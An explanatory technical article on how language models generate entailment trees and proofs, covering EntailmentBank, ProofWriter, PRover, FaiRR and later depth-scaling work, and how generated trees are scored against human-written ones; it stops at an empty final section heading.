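# Language Models That Write Entailment Trees and Proofs: How the Steps Are Checked and Whether They Support the Answers

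## What is an entailment tree, and when does it support an answer?

An entailment tree explains an answer in ordinary sentences, through small inferences that lead from a few facts to the answer. Language models, which are programs that learn from text to predict the next word, can write such trees to explain their answers. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) proposed the format in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* and published EntailmentBank, the first collection of multistep trees, which annotators wrote for school science questions. They wanted to show the whole line of reasoning from known facts to an answer, whereas most explanation systems at the time showed a sentence or two of evidence. Researchers often call the trees "proofs". Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) also use the word in *Entailer*, but warn that it is approximate because the trees lack the guarantees of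 a formal deduction.

### A tree built by hand

One question that Tafjord and colleagues print is which of four things a magnet will stick to: a belt buckle, a wooden table, a plastic cup or a paper plate. This is a multi-hop question, meaning that the answer requires combining two or more facts. Few people have read a sentence about magnets and belt buckles, but most know what buckles are made of and what magnets attract.

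The hypothesis restates the question and a candidate answer as one declarative sentence, here "A magnet will stick to a belt buckle." The other three answer options give rival hypotheses, such as "A magnet will stick to a wooden table." The facts "Metal is sometimes magnetic" and "A belt buckle is made of metal" lead to the conclusion "A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic." Combining that conclusion with a third fact, "A magnet will stick to magnetic metals," gives the hypothesis.

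```
A magnet will stick to a belt buckle.            [hypothesis]
├── A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic.         [intermediate conclusion]
│   ├── Metal is sometimes magnetic.             [leaf]
│   └── A belt buckle is made of metal.          [leaf]
└── A magnet will stick to magnetic metals.      [leaf]
```

A premise is a sentence from which a conclusion is inferred. The leaves are the premises at the ends of the branches, which are not derived from anything else in the tree. A person may supply them, a search program may retrieve them from a collection of texts, or the model may generate them as assumptions. An intermediate conclusion is a new sentence derived on the way to the hypothesis and then used as a premise. A step is one inference from a set of premises to one conclusion. This tree has three leaves and two steps.

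The size of each step is partly a matter of choice. Someone could go from the three leaves to the hypothesis in one step, and Dalvi and colleagues point out that the same leaves often allow several valid trees. They told their annotators to make only one inference per step, such as placing a thing in a class or applying one rule, and to include everything a young child would need to know.

### What "entails" means here

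In every step of a tree, the premises are meant to entail the conclusion. Following earlier work on language understanding, Dalvi and colleagues count a conclusion as entailed if it is one that "a person would typically infer". *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli and colleagues, 2011) gives a fuller definition, in which a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, given an ordinary understanding of language and ordinary background knowledge.

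Logical consequence is a stricter relation. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) distinguish formal entailment from entailment that depends on what words mean. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", because the inference holds whatever "tall" and "thin" mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only given the meanings of the words, which rule out any situation where the first is true and the second false. Everyday inference is looser than both. People who hear that some students passed an exam conclude that some did not, though the sentence would still be true if they had all passed.

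*Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from the wording by paraphrase or grammar, from implied ones, which require a further mental step such as logical reasoning or applying world knowledge. Most steps in an entailment tree would count as implied under this division, since combining two facts is a further step.

The magnet tree passes the everyday test but fails the logical one. If some metals are magnetic and buckles are metal, it does not follow that any buckle is magnetic, because they might all be brass. A person accepts the step anyway, knowing that many buckles contain steel. The question also makes the step easier to accept, because the other options are a wooden table and a paper plate, and a buckle is the best choice even if it is only sometimes magnetic. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural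 Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, define a good step as one in which proving the premises would be enough to prove the hypothesis in the context of the question.

Under the looser standard, reasonable steps can lead to a false conclusion. Tafjord and colleagues found this argument among their system's mistakes: seeds are often found inside fruits, and a strawberry is a kind of fruit, so seeds are often found inside a strawberry. Both the facts and the reasoning seem reasonable, as they remarked, but strawberries are an exception. The risk of error also grows with the number of steps in a tree. If each of three steps holds 90% of the time, and they fail independently, all three hold only about 73% of the time.

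Arkoudas and Batzoglou object to the standard itself, which they call "entailment by democracy". In 2006 the linguist Christopher Manning argued that awake, careful and moderately well informed people should judge inferences, rather than semanticists. Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept this as a way to study how people use language, but they deny that it can settle whether an inference is correct, because psychologists have documented many fallacies that most people commit, and a model could score well by reproducing them.

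Annotators also disagree about whether a step is valid. Weir and colleagues compared two earlier collections in which annotators had marked whether model-written premises entail a hypothesis, and found raw agreement of 70% in one and 61% in the other. They blame the instructions, which had annotators judge little more than whether the reasoning went wrong and let each choose a standard between strict deduction and fallible common sense. Their own protocol borrows from informal logic, the study of everyday argument. Annotators use a list of more than thirty conditions to score the relevance, acceptability and sufficiency of the premises. Agreement rose to 79%, but the annotators were four of the paper's authors, who had drawn up the list together, so outsiders might well agree less. Even under good conditions, then, calling a step in a tree "valid" is closer to saying that careful readers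 would accept it than to saying it is logically valid.

### What a tree adds to a list of sentences

Before 2021, the explanation of a multi-hop answer was usually a list of sentences. For *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers wrote questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia paragraph and marked the "supporting facts", the sentences that determine each answer. One question asks for the former band of the member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the band's album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the explanation consists of the sentence numbers 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7.

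A reader who looks up those sentences still has to work out the reasoning, because the list doesn't show which sentences belong together or include the intermediate conclusions they support. Sentences 4, 6 and 7 concern Mother Love Bone, its frontman Andrew Wood, and Wood's death days before the band's debut album was due. Together they support the first intermediate conclusion, that Wood is the member the question describes. According to sentence 2, the lead singer of another band was Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone", and sentence 1 contains that band's name. These two sentences support the second intermediate conclusion, that Wood sang for Malfunkshun before Mother Love Bone. The two conclusions together give the answer.

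Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, noticed a further problem with the same example. Sentence 1 states both that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, but the reasoning uses only the second fact. A system can therefore pick the right sentences without using the right information in them. Inoue and colleagues asked instead for a "derivation", a small set of facts that each link two noun phrases by a verb phrase such as "is lead singer of". Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, kept whole sentences but required that they jointly entail a stated conclusion. Each of their chains has two sentences, so it amounts to a tree with a single step.

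Dalvi and colleagues extended this by joining several such steps, writing out the intermediate conclusions and identifying the premises of each one. Readers can then see where an explanation goes wrong. Tafjord and colleagues imagine a system that says a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. The user can reply that copper is not magnetic, which corrects the sentence that caused the error. A bare "yes" would give the user nothing to correct, and a list of sentences about pennies and magnets would give them little more.

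One advantage of a list of quoted sentences is that the reader can look up every item in its source. In a tree, the model writes the intermediate conclusions, and in some systems the leaves as well. The reader can inspect more of the reasoning in a tree, but there is also more text that may be wrong.

### Four conditions

Tafjord and colleagues count a tree as a valid chain of reasoning for its hypothesis if all the leaves are true and all the steps are valid. (Logicians would call such an argument sound. They call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true.) When a machine writes the tree, the tree must also do more than restate the answer, and the system must have used the tree to reach the answer. Any one of these four conditions can fail while the other three hold.

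**Every step is valid.** Tafjord and colleagues' system, Entailer, started from two true premises, that cooking food requires heating it and that fire can be used to heat things. It concluded that cooking food requires someone to build a fire, which is false because an electric stove can cook food without one. The step is invalid because the premises show only that a fire would be enough, not that it is necessary.

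A correct answer at the root of a tree is poor evidence that the steps beneath it hold, and invalid steps are harder to spot when the conclusion is right. Weir and colleagues discuss a model-written argument that erosion best explains why the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that the canyon's landscape has changed by becoming wider, that erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. The premises and conclusion are true, but the premises don't connect erosion to this particular widening. The same argument could be made for any other process that changes landscapes. Weir and colleagues gave the step two points out of five for sufficiency.

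**Every leaf is true.** Tafjord and colleagues report a tree for the hypothesis that a rabbit has six legs. Its leaves are "A rabbit is an animal" and "Animals have six legs". The step is valid, because if animals had six legs, rabbits would too. But the second leaf is false, and so is the conclusion. If the hypothesis were about an ant instead, the same false leaf would lead to a true conclusion, so a correct answer does not show that the leaves are true.

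The scores from Weir and colleagues show how much it matters whether the premises are true. For science questions, they judged both the truth of the premises and the reasoning, and no argument for a wrong answer passed. For HotpotQA questions, they did not judge whether the premises were true, because few readers know offhand whether an obscure fact about an actor is correct. Some arguments for wrong answers then passed because their premises, if true, would entail those answers.

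**The tree does more than restate the answer.** Suppose the explanation for the belt buckle were "A magnet will stick to a belt buckle because belt buckles are things that magnets stick to." The step is valid, and the leaf is as true as the hypothesis, but anyone who doubted the hypothesis would doubt the leaf for the same reason. Tafjord and colleagues call such cases near-tautologies, in which one premise repeats the hypothesis in slightly different words and the others add little.

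This condition needs some care, because strictly speaking every deduction only unpacks what its premises already contain. Arkoudas and Batzoglou respond to this old observation by noting that people plainly learn things from Euclid's theorems that they could not see in his postulates. A tree is informative in the same way when no single leaf gives away the answer and a reader could accept each leaf before deciding whether the hypothesis is true. Informativeness is a matter of degree. Tafjord and colleagues mention the claim that Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System, which one can derive from two others: the largest planet has the greatest mass, and Jupiter has the greatest mass. Neither premise repeats the claim, yet someone unsure about Jupiter's size is unlikely to be surer about its mass.

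**The system reached its answer by way of the tree.** A model might choose "belt buckle" because the word often appears near "metal" and "magnet" in its training text, and only afterwards write the tree shown earlier. That tree would have acceptable steps, true leaves and real content, but it would not have influenced the choice. A tree that led to the answer is called faithful, though Tafjord and colleagues also use the word for an answer that merely follows from its reasoning.

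Entailer can choose an answer in two ways. In one, it builds trees for all the candidate answers and returns the answer whose tree scores highest. In the other, it also judges each answer directly, without a tree, and returns the answer that receives the highest confidence from either method. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that in the second mode the tree is not always a faithful explanation, because the chosen answer may not be the one with the best tree.

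A reader who knows the subject well enough can check the steps, the leaves and the content from the tree alone. Judging faithfulness also requires knowing how the system works or running experiments on it. A tree written after the system has chosen its answer may be an excellent reason to believe that magnets stick to belt buckles, but it doesn't explain why the system gave that answer or help predict what it will do with the next question.

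### Two directions of search

To build a tree, a system has to find both the leaves and the steps, and it can start from either the known facts or the hypothesis. Forward chaining derives new conclusions from known facts, adds them to those facts, and repeats this until it derives the hypothesis. For the magnet question, it would start by combining the two sentences about metal.

Backward chaining starts from the hypothesis and looks for premises that would entail it. It then treats each premise as a new hypothesis, until every branch ends in a given fact or a sentence that the model rates as true. For the magnet question, the first premises would be that belt buckles are sometimes magnetic and that magnets stick to magnetic metals. The next step would be to look for premises that support the claim about buckles.

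## How does a language model write a proof from stated facts and rules?

Everyday inferences are hard to grade because careful readers disagree about which ones hold. So researchers first taught models to write proofs on artificial problems, where the input contains every fact and rule a proof needs and a program can work out what follows. The facts and rules a proof starts from, called its leaves, are assumed to be true, so a proof can go wrong only in its choice of leaves or in its steps.

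### Facts and rules from templates

This line of work began in 2020 with RuleTaker, a collection of problems by Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson. Each problem has a hypothesis and a "theory", which is a list of facts and if-then rules in English. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, print a theory that includes these sentences:

```
fact5:    Charlie is big.
fact16:   Charlie is blue.
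rule11:   If someone is blue then they are kind.
rule12:   Kind people are young.
rule18:   If someone is big and young then they are quiet.
```

The hypothesis is "Charlie is quiet." Charlie is blue, so he is kind, and kind people are young. Since he is also big, he is quiet. The theory contains distractors, such as "Dave is white."

Clark and colleagues generated small logic programs and used templates to turn each fact and rule into English. Because every theory comes from a formal program, they could compute the correct answers and all the possible proofs. Some questions have more than 3,000 proofs. The depth of a proof is the number of rules applied in sequence along its longest branch. A question of depth 0 only requires finding a stated fact, while the question about Charlie has depth 3. The five main datasets have maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and each contains about 100,000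 questions.

Some answers depend on how one treats missing information. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement without a proof counts as false, which logicians call "negation as failure". Under the open-world assumption, a statement is false only if its negation has a proof, and unknown if neither the statement nor its negation has one.

Charlie's theory also contains the fact that Erin is young and a rule that anyone young and not kind is big. None of the sentences mentioned here shows that Erin is kind, so in a closed world she counts as not kind. That makes her big, and being big and young makes her quiet. In an open world none of this follows, and "Erin is quiet" is unknown. Adding a fact can also remove a closed-world conclusion. If the theory included "Erin is blue", she would be kind, and the rule would no longer make her big.

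The original RuleTaker problems use the closed-world assumption. Tafjord and colleagues fixed some inconsistencies in how those problems handled "not" and added an open-world version with three possible answers.

### PRover chooses the parts of a proof

Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model used mainly to classify text, to label each hypothesis true or false, but its output included no reasons for the label. *PROVER* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) extended the same model to produce a proof along with the answer.

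PRover treats a proof as a network of facts and rules. A link from a fact to a rule means that the rule uses the fact, and a link from one rule to another means that the second rule uses the first one's conclusion. In Charlie's proof, one chain runs from fact16 through rule11 and rule12 to rule18, and another link runs from fact5 to rule18.

PRover doesn't write any of this as text. RoBERTa converts the theory and the question into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and three classifiers work from them:

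- The answer classifier predicts true or false from a vector for the whole input.
- The item classifier estimates whether each fact and rule belongs in the proof. It also considers one special item that stands for everything denied through negation as failure.
- The link classifier takes each ordered pair of items and estimates whether a link runs from the first to the second. Its input includes the difference between their vectors, which changes sign with the order and so indicates direction.

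Some links make no sense, such as a link from one fact to another or from a rule back to a given fact. Saha and colleagues left these out of the training. But the link classifier scores each pair separately, so its choices may still add up to a proof in disconnected pieces. PRover therefore makes the final selection by integer linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices under fixed constraints. Each possible link has a variable *e*, which is 1 if the link is in the proof and 0 if not. With *p* as the classifier's probability for that link, the program maximizes this sum over all links:

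```
sum of [ p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e) ]
```

Without constraints, the program would keep every link with a probability above one half. Suppose the classifier gives the link from rule11 to rule12 a probability of 0.4. Leaving the link out adds 0.6 to the sum and including it adds 0.4, so the program would leave it out and cut Charlie's proof in two. The constraints require a connected proof, so the program has to join the two pieces. It will include this link if every other link that could join them has a lower probability.

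Saha and colleagues use an imaginary flow to express connectedness in a form the program can handle. For Charlie's proof, five units enter at one item, and each of the five items drains one unit. All five units can drain only if the selected links connect every item to the entry point.

These constraints restrict only the shape of the proof, so a connected proof could still link "Charlie is big" to the rule about blue people. PRover also leaves out the intermediate conclusions, so the reader has to work out what each rule yields.

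### ProofWriter writes the proof as text

Tafjord and colleagues replaced the classifiers with T5, a model that takes in text and produces text. They used its largest version, with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it in two ways.

In the all-at-once version, the model receives the theory and the question and writes the answer followed by the whole proof. Since a model writes from left to right, the proof has to fit on a line. Charlie's proof looks like this:

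```
# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16
```

The percent sign attaches a conclusion to the rule that yields it. The symbol "#" means that the next item follows from whatever comes after that item, and "&" comes before two conditions. Both symbols precede the items they apply to, so the line needs no brackets. Here, rule18 yields conc1 on two conditions, fact5 and conc2. Rule12 yields conc2 from conc3, which comes from rule11 and fact16. The model then writes out the three conclusions, that Charlie is quiet (conc1), young (conc2) and kind (conc3).

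The line starts at the root of the tree, so the model has to name rule18 as the last step before writing anything that shows Charlie is young.

The iterative version works from the leaves upward. The model receives the theory without the question and writes one conclusion that follows by a single rule, along with the rule and facts behind it. A surrounding program adds the conclusion to the theory as a new numbered sentence and runs the model again. For Charlie, the loop can go as follows:

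1. From fact16 and rule11, the model writes "Charlie is kind."
2. From that new sentence and rule12, it writes "Charlie is young."
3. From "Charlie is young", fact5 and rule18, it writes "Charlie is quiet."

The loop continues past this point because the model has no information about the question. It stops when the model outputs "None", meaning that nothing new follows. The program then looks for the hypothesis among the conclusions. If it finds "Charlie is quiet", the answer is true, and the program assembles the proof by tracing back through the recorded steps. If it finds the negation, the answer is false. If it finds neither, "Charlie is quiet" is false in a closed world and unknown in an open one.

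To train this version, Tafjord and colleagues broke each theory into a series of one-step examples. A theory with three conclusions gives four examples. In the first, the input is the theory alone and the output is one of its conclusions. In the next two, the input also includes the earlier conclusions, and the output is a new one. In the last, the input includes the theory and all three conclusions, and the output is "None". The conclusions are in random order, except that each comes after any others it depends on.

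Each run of the iterative version makes only one step, however deep the full proof is. This helps with deep proofs. After training on depths up to 3, the iterative version wrote correct proofs for 88% of closed-world questions at depth 5, compared with 27% for the all-at-once version.

### Rules that people wrote by hand

A model could learn the quirks of RuleTaker's templates without learning to apply rules in general. Clark and colleagues therefore included six test sets with handwritten theories, known together as Birds-Electricity. Two of the sets restate an old logic problem about birds, in which, for example, a wounded bird is abnormal. These two differ only in phrasing, such as "Bill is flying" versus "Bill can fly". The other four sets describe toy electrical circuits. Each has five to twelve general rules, and each example adds a few facts about one circuit and a question, such as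 whether the light bulb is glowing.

Tafjord and colleagues tested all three designs on these sets without any training on them. They counted a proof as correct only if it exactly matched a reference proof, ignoring the intermediate conclusions, which PRover does not produce.

| System | Depths in training | Correct answers | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRover | up to 5 | 86.5% | 80.5% |
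| ProofWriter, all at once | up to 5 | 85.5% | 84.5% |
| ProofWriter, iterative | up to 3 | 97.0% | 97.0% |

ProofWriter differs from PRover in model size as well as method, since T5 is much larger than RoBERTa. The two versions of ProofWriter use the same underlying model, so the gap of more than twelve points between them is better evidence for generating proofs one step at a time. But about 80% of the 5,270 questions come from one circuit set with twelve rules, so that set largely determines the totals. On the bird sets, which have 40 questions each, the all-at-once version got every proof right, while the iterative version missed two in each set.

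Tafjord and colleagues also trained ProofWriter to find a single missing fact that would make a hypothesis provable, but this skill transferred less well. In one example, the hypothesis "Dave is rough" can't be proved from the stated facts, but the rules say that smart people are rough and young people are smart. The model outputs "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart", either of which would complete a proof. It found exactly the right set of missing facts for about 94% of questions on templated theories, but for only 84% on Birds-Electricity.

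### FaiRR limits what the composing model receives

In the iterative version of ProofWriter, the model writes each conclusion before it names the premises, and it has the whole theory as input. Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, objected that the model may therefore use sentences other than the ones it cites. They gave ProofWriter the rule that blue people are quiet and the fact that Chris is blue, and it correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When they added "Steve is blue", it concluded that Dave is quiet. It cited the rule and the fact about Chris, though the input contained nobody named Dave. (Dave does appear in RuleTaker's templated theories.)

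FaiRR divides each step among three models, which Sanyal and colleagues trained separately. For Charlie's first step:

- The rule selector receives the hypothesis, all the facts and all the rules, and picks rule11.
- The fact selector receives the hypothesis, rule11 and all the facts, and picks fact16.
- The composer receives only "If someone is blue then they are kind" and "Charlie is blue", and writes "Charlie is kind."

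The system adds the new sentence to the facts and repeats the cycle until the rule selector outputs a stop signal instead of a rule. As in ProofWriter, a fixed program then looks for the hypothesis or its negation among the facts. The composer can still draw a wrong conclusion, but the only sentences in the theory that can influence the conclusion's wording are the selected rule and facts.

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether this made the system less dependent on familiar words. They took theories of depth 3 and replaced the names, the attributes or both with words absent from the training data. For example, "Charlie" might become "Paul" and "blue" might become "soft". The proofs otherwise stayed the same. FaiRR and ProofWriter had both trained on depths up to 3, and ProofWriter used a smaller version of T5 here, the one FaiRR uses as its composer.

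| Test theories | ProofWriter, iterative: correct proofs | FaiRR: correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| New names | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| New attributes | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| New names and attributes | 93.4% | 94.3% |

FaiRR's advantage comes almost entirely from questions with new names. These averages understate that advantage because they include many questions that need no proof or only a stated fact, and both systems almost always get those right. With new names at depth 3, ProofWriter's proofs were correct for 68% of questions and FaiRR's for 86%. But FaiRR did slightly worse than ProofWriter with new attributes, so limiting the composer's input did not make the system more robust to new words in general. Oddly, ProofWriter did better when both names and attributes changed than when only names did.

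Neither system handled freer language well. In another part of RuleTaker, crowd workers rewrote the templated sentences, so that "Bob is cold" might become "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". After training only on templated sentences, ProofWriter answered just 62% of the questions about the rewritten ones correctly, and FaiRR's accuracy was similar. FaiRR improved quickly once Sanyal and colleagues added a tenth of the rewritten training examples to its training data.

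FaiRR's weakness is stopping too early. Sanyal and colleagues examined 50 of its errors and found that 80% came from a premature stop signal, compared with 50% for ProofWriter. This lowers FaiRR's accuracy most on proofs deeper than those in training. At depth 5, its proofs were correct for 68% of questions, while the iterative ProofWriter's were correct for 82%.

### The cost of deriving everything

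ProofWriter's loop derives everything that follows from the theory before looking for the answer. Asked about Charlie in a closed world, it would also work out that Erin is big and quiet. Theories in the depth-5 dataset have nine or ten conclusions on average and as many as 21, though a question may need only one of them. Each conclusion requires another run of the model and adds a sentence to the input. T5's default limit was 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Tafjord and colleagues report that a few theories reached it.

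Larger collections of facts make the problem much worse. A thousand sentences contain almost 500,000 pairs, so a system combining every pair would spend nearly all its time drawing conclusions it doesn't need. Tafjord and colleagues suggested either extending the most promising conclusions first or working backward from the hypothesis.

FaiRR's selectors take the hypothesis into account, so they can favor steps that lead toward it. Sanyal and colleagues timed FaiRR and ProofWriter on theories from the depth-5 dataset. ProofWriter took about an hour for the questions at each depth, because it always derives everything it can. FaiRR took 7 minutes at depth 0 and 28 minutes at depth 4, and was about 3.5 times faster on average. Part of the speedup comes from the composer's shorter input.

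FaiRR is faster than ProofWriter, but at greater depths it missed about 5% of the conclusions needed for the proof, whereas ProofWriter missed none. Nearly all the conclusions FaiRR did generate were needed. When Sanyal and colleagues limited the number of conclusions, FaiRR did better under tight limits, but at a limit of ten, ProofWriter matched it and sometimes did better.

### Deeper proofs with newer models

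In May 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues returned to artificial proofs in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, using much deeper trees and general-purpose language models. Each problem offers four candidate conclusions, only one of which is provable. They build a proof tree for each candidate, starting from the conclusion, and then break three of the trees by removing a fact or rule or by reversing a "not". Random five-letter strings replace words like "blue" and "kind", so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Random guessing is right 25% of the time.

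They first tested six models without special training, on problems that combine "and", "or", "not" and rules that apply to anyone. GPT-4o's accuracy was close to chance by depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1's by depth 20. Four reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did better on deep problems but became clearly less accurate beyond depth 12. The best of them, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was still above chance at depth 32. There were only 30 problems at each depth, so small differences between models mean little, and newer models may be able to solve deeper problems. Wang and colleagues note that Rameshkumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 on problems about graphs, where reasoning models did well up to a certain complexity and then failed abruptly.

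Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempts that are rewarded more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer. For each depth *D*, they counted the training steps *T* that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy, and found that *T* grows in proportion to *D* raised to a fixed power. The power was 1.05 for simple if-then rules and 2.60 for the richest logic, so doubling the depth roughly doubles the training needed for simple rules and multiplies it by six for the richest logic. Starting with shallow problems and gradually adding deeper ones lowered the power for the richest logic to 2.30.

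Training on deeper proofs also extended the range of unseen depths the model could handle. But in the richest logic, the two models trained on the deepest proofs, up to depths 12 and 14, fell to chance at about three times those depths.

Some earlier researchers had suspected that models of this type cannot learn long chains of reasoning, because training them to imitate correct text word by word had failed to teach it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the training, not the model's design. Their results support this for the depths they tried, and most of the pattern held for a model twice the size and for one from another family. But they trained to a depth of only 14 in the richest logic, and every model they tested beyond its training depth eventually failed. The experiments show that training can extend the depth a model can handle, using increasing resources, but not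 that it can remove the limit altogether.

They also trained the same model on correct written proofs, the method used for ProofWriter and FaiRR. It then reached 97% accuracy on new problems with depths up to 8, compared with 90% after reinforcement learning. But training on proofs lowered its average score on eight mathematics and science tests from 49% to 24%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 56%. This loss matters much more for a general assistant than for a system that only writes proofs.

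Since the reward ignored the written reasoning, a model could have learned to reach correct answers through bad steps. Wang and colleagues extracted the statements from the reasoning in attempts with correct answers and checked them with a theorem prover, a program that tests whether a statement follows logically. After reinforcement learning, 94.6% of the statements followed from the theory, and in 89.4% of these attempts the statements before the answer were enough to prove the answer. They consider the second figure conservative because their check can reject valid arguments that work by elimination. The model trained on written proofs scored about 98% on both measures.

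After reinforcement learning, these attempts contained about 50 statements each, so even though 94.6% of the statements followed from the theory, an average of nearly three per attempt did not. The check tested each statement against the whole theory rather than the premises the model had used, so a correct statement reached by a faulty step could still pass.

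## How often are whole trees correct on school science questions?

A program can work out every correct proof for artificial problems, but not for school science questions in ordinary English. Dalvi and colleagues therefore scored trees automatically by comparing each generated tree with one that a person had written for the same question, known as the gold tree.

### How EntailmentBank was made

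The questions come from ARC, a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions for grade-school students. Three student annotators wrote trees for 1,840 of them, chosen at random. For each question, a web-based tool listed facts likely to be relevant from WorldTree, a collection of science and general knowledge. The annotators picked the facts they needed, added any that were missing, and worked upward from the leaves to the hypothesis. Another author then reviewed each step. Each tree took about 20 minutes, for a total of about 600 hours of paid work.

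The trees contain 5,881 steps in total, or 3.2 per tree. (The paper's introduction gives an older average of 2.7.) Half the trees have only one or two steps, and the largest have 17. Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, print a small example:

```
Notebook paper can be recycled many times.             [hypothesis]
├── Notebook paper is recyclable.                      [intermediate conclusion]
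│   ├── Paper is recyclable.                           [leaf]
│   └── Notebook paper is a kind of paper.             [leaf]
└── Recyclable means a material can be                 [leaf]
    recycled or reused many times.
```

Dalvi and colleagues defined three tasks, which differ in the sentences that the model has to work with:

- In the gold-leaves task, it receives only the leaves of the gold tree.
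- In the distractor task, it receives the same leaves mixed with 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences.
- In the full-corpus task, it has to find the leaves in a collection of about 11,000 sentences.

All three tasks also give the model the question, the correct answer and the hypothesis, so it only has to explain the answer, not choose it.

### How a tree is scored

The scoring program first matches intermediate conclusions in the generated tree to those in the gold tree. It collects all the leaves beneath each conclusion, then pairs each generated conclusion with the gold conclusion that has the most similar set of leaves. It measures this with Jaccard similarity, the number of leaves in both sets divided by the number in either set. The program does not use the wording of the conclusions to pair them.

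The program then makes three comparisons:

- **Leaves.** The generated tree should have the same leaves as the gold tree.
- **Steps.** A step counts as correct only if its premises are exactly those of the matching gold step.
- **Intermediate conclusions.** A model called BLEURT rates how similar each conclusion is in meaning to its gold counterpart, and any rating above 0.28 counts as a match.

Each comparison gives an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the gold items that the model found. The overall score counts a tree as correct only if all its leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions match, so one wrong leaf reduces the tree's score to zero.

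Under this method, only the gold tree and its reorderings count as correct. In the full-corpus task, a model might find other sentences that could replace the gold leaves, so for each question Dalvi and colleagues removed the closest substitutes from the collection.

### EntailmentWriter's results

Dalvi and colleagues also trained the first models for these tasks, called EntailmentWriter. They adapted the all-at-once version of ProofWriter and used the same version of T5. EntailmentWriter writes the whole tree as one line of text, but unlike ProofWriter it starts from the leaves. If the three leaves about paper are numbered so that the definition of "recyclable" is sent1, the line reads:

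```
sent2 & sent3 -> int1: notebook paper is recyclable; int1 & sent1 -> hypot
```

The full collection is too long for T5's input, so in the full-corpus task a separate retrieval model picks 25 sentences, and the EntailmentWriter trained with distractors builds a tree from them. For each kind of tree part, the table gives the share of the 340 test questions for which every part of that kind matched the gold tree.

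| Task | Leaves | Steps | Intermediate conclusions | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold leaves | 89.4% | 38.2% | 38.5% | 35.3% |
| Distractors | 48.8% | 27.7% | 31.5% | 25.6% |
| Full corpus | 3.8% | 2.9% | 7.1% | 2.9% |

With the gold leaves supplied, most failures come from combining them differently from the annotators. Adding distractors lowers the score by another ten points. The score drops much more in the full-corpus task, partly because retrieval found only 66.1% of the needed sentences on average. A tree needs all of its leaves, and according to Ribeiro and colleagues, EntailmentWriter's retriever found the complete set for only about 35% of questions. Some leaves, such as "A ball rolls down a hill," are not in the collection because they describe the situation in the question.

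The match rate also falls sharply as trees get larger, which the averages don't show. In the distractor task, EntailmentWriter matched 79% of one-step gold trees, 18% of two-step trees, and three of the 169 trees with three or more steps. One-step trees account for 69 of its 87 successes, and for those the model only had to pick out the right leaves, since the conclusion is the hypothesis. With a larger tree, a model has more chances to make a mistake but also more ways to build a good tree that differs from the gold one.

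### Valid trees that score zero

Suppose an annotator had gone from the three leaves about paper to the hypothesis in a single step, and a model first concluded "Notebook paper is recyclable" and then reached the hypothesis. The model reasoned at least as carefully, and it would score 100% for leaves because it used the same ones. But it would score zero for steps, because neither of its steps has the same three premises as the annotator's. Dalvi and colleagues report that splitting one three-premise step into two is the most common reason a valid tree fails.

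To see how much this matters, they rated 50 randomly chosen trees from the gold-leaves task themselves and accepted 58%, compared with 35.6% (later corrected to 35.3%) by the automatic score. With only 50 trees, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 72%.

*METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a better-controlled comparison, in which three students judged the trees that three systems produced for the same 100 questions. The students mostly agreed with one another. For a smaller version of EntailmentWriter, they accepted 46% of the trees in the gold-leaves task, compared with 35% by the automatic score, and 26% in the distractor task, compared with 21%. Across all three systems and both tasks, the students' acceptance rate was 5 to 17 percentage points higher than the automatic score. The automatic score is too low, but probably by less than the first estimate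 of about 20 points, at least for EntailmentWriter.

The score for intermediate conclusions can also be too high. Hong and colleagues describe a tree in which the model combined a gold leaf with a distractor and drew a conclusion that did not follow. The gold tree had only one step, so the scoring program paired the bad conclusion with the hypothesis and scored the two as similar enough to match. The model's root also matched, because the hypothesis is given in the input. The tree therefore received a perfect score for its intermediate conclusions even though none of its steps matched. BLEURT also accepted about one in five of the conclusions that people had rejected when Dalvi and colleagues compared it with human ratings of 300 examples.

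Hong and colleagues also found a bug in the official scoring program, which checked whether the conclusions a model wrote were correct but not whether any were missing. The original publication reported that all intermediate conclusions were correct in 52.9% of EntailmentWriter's trees in the gold-leaves task, but the updated figure is 38.5%. The overall score hardly changed, because it also requires the leaves and steps to match.

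### What goes wrong in the trees

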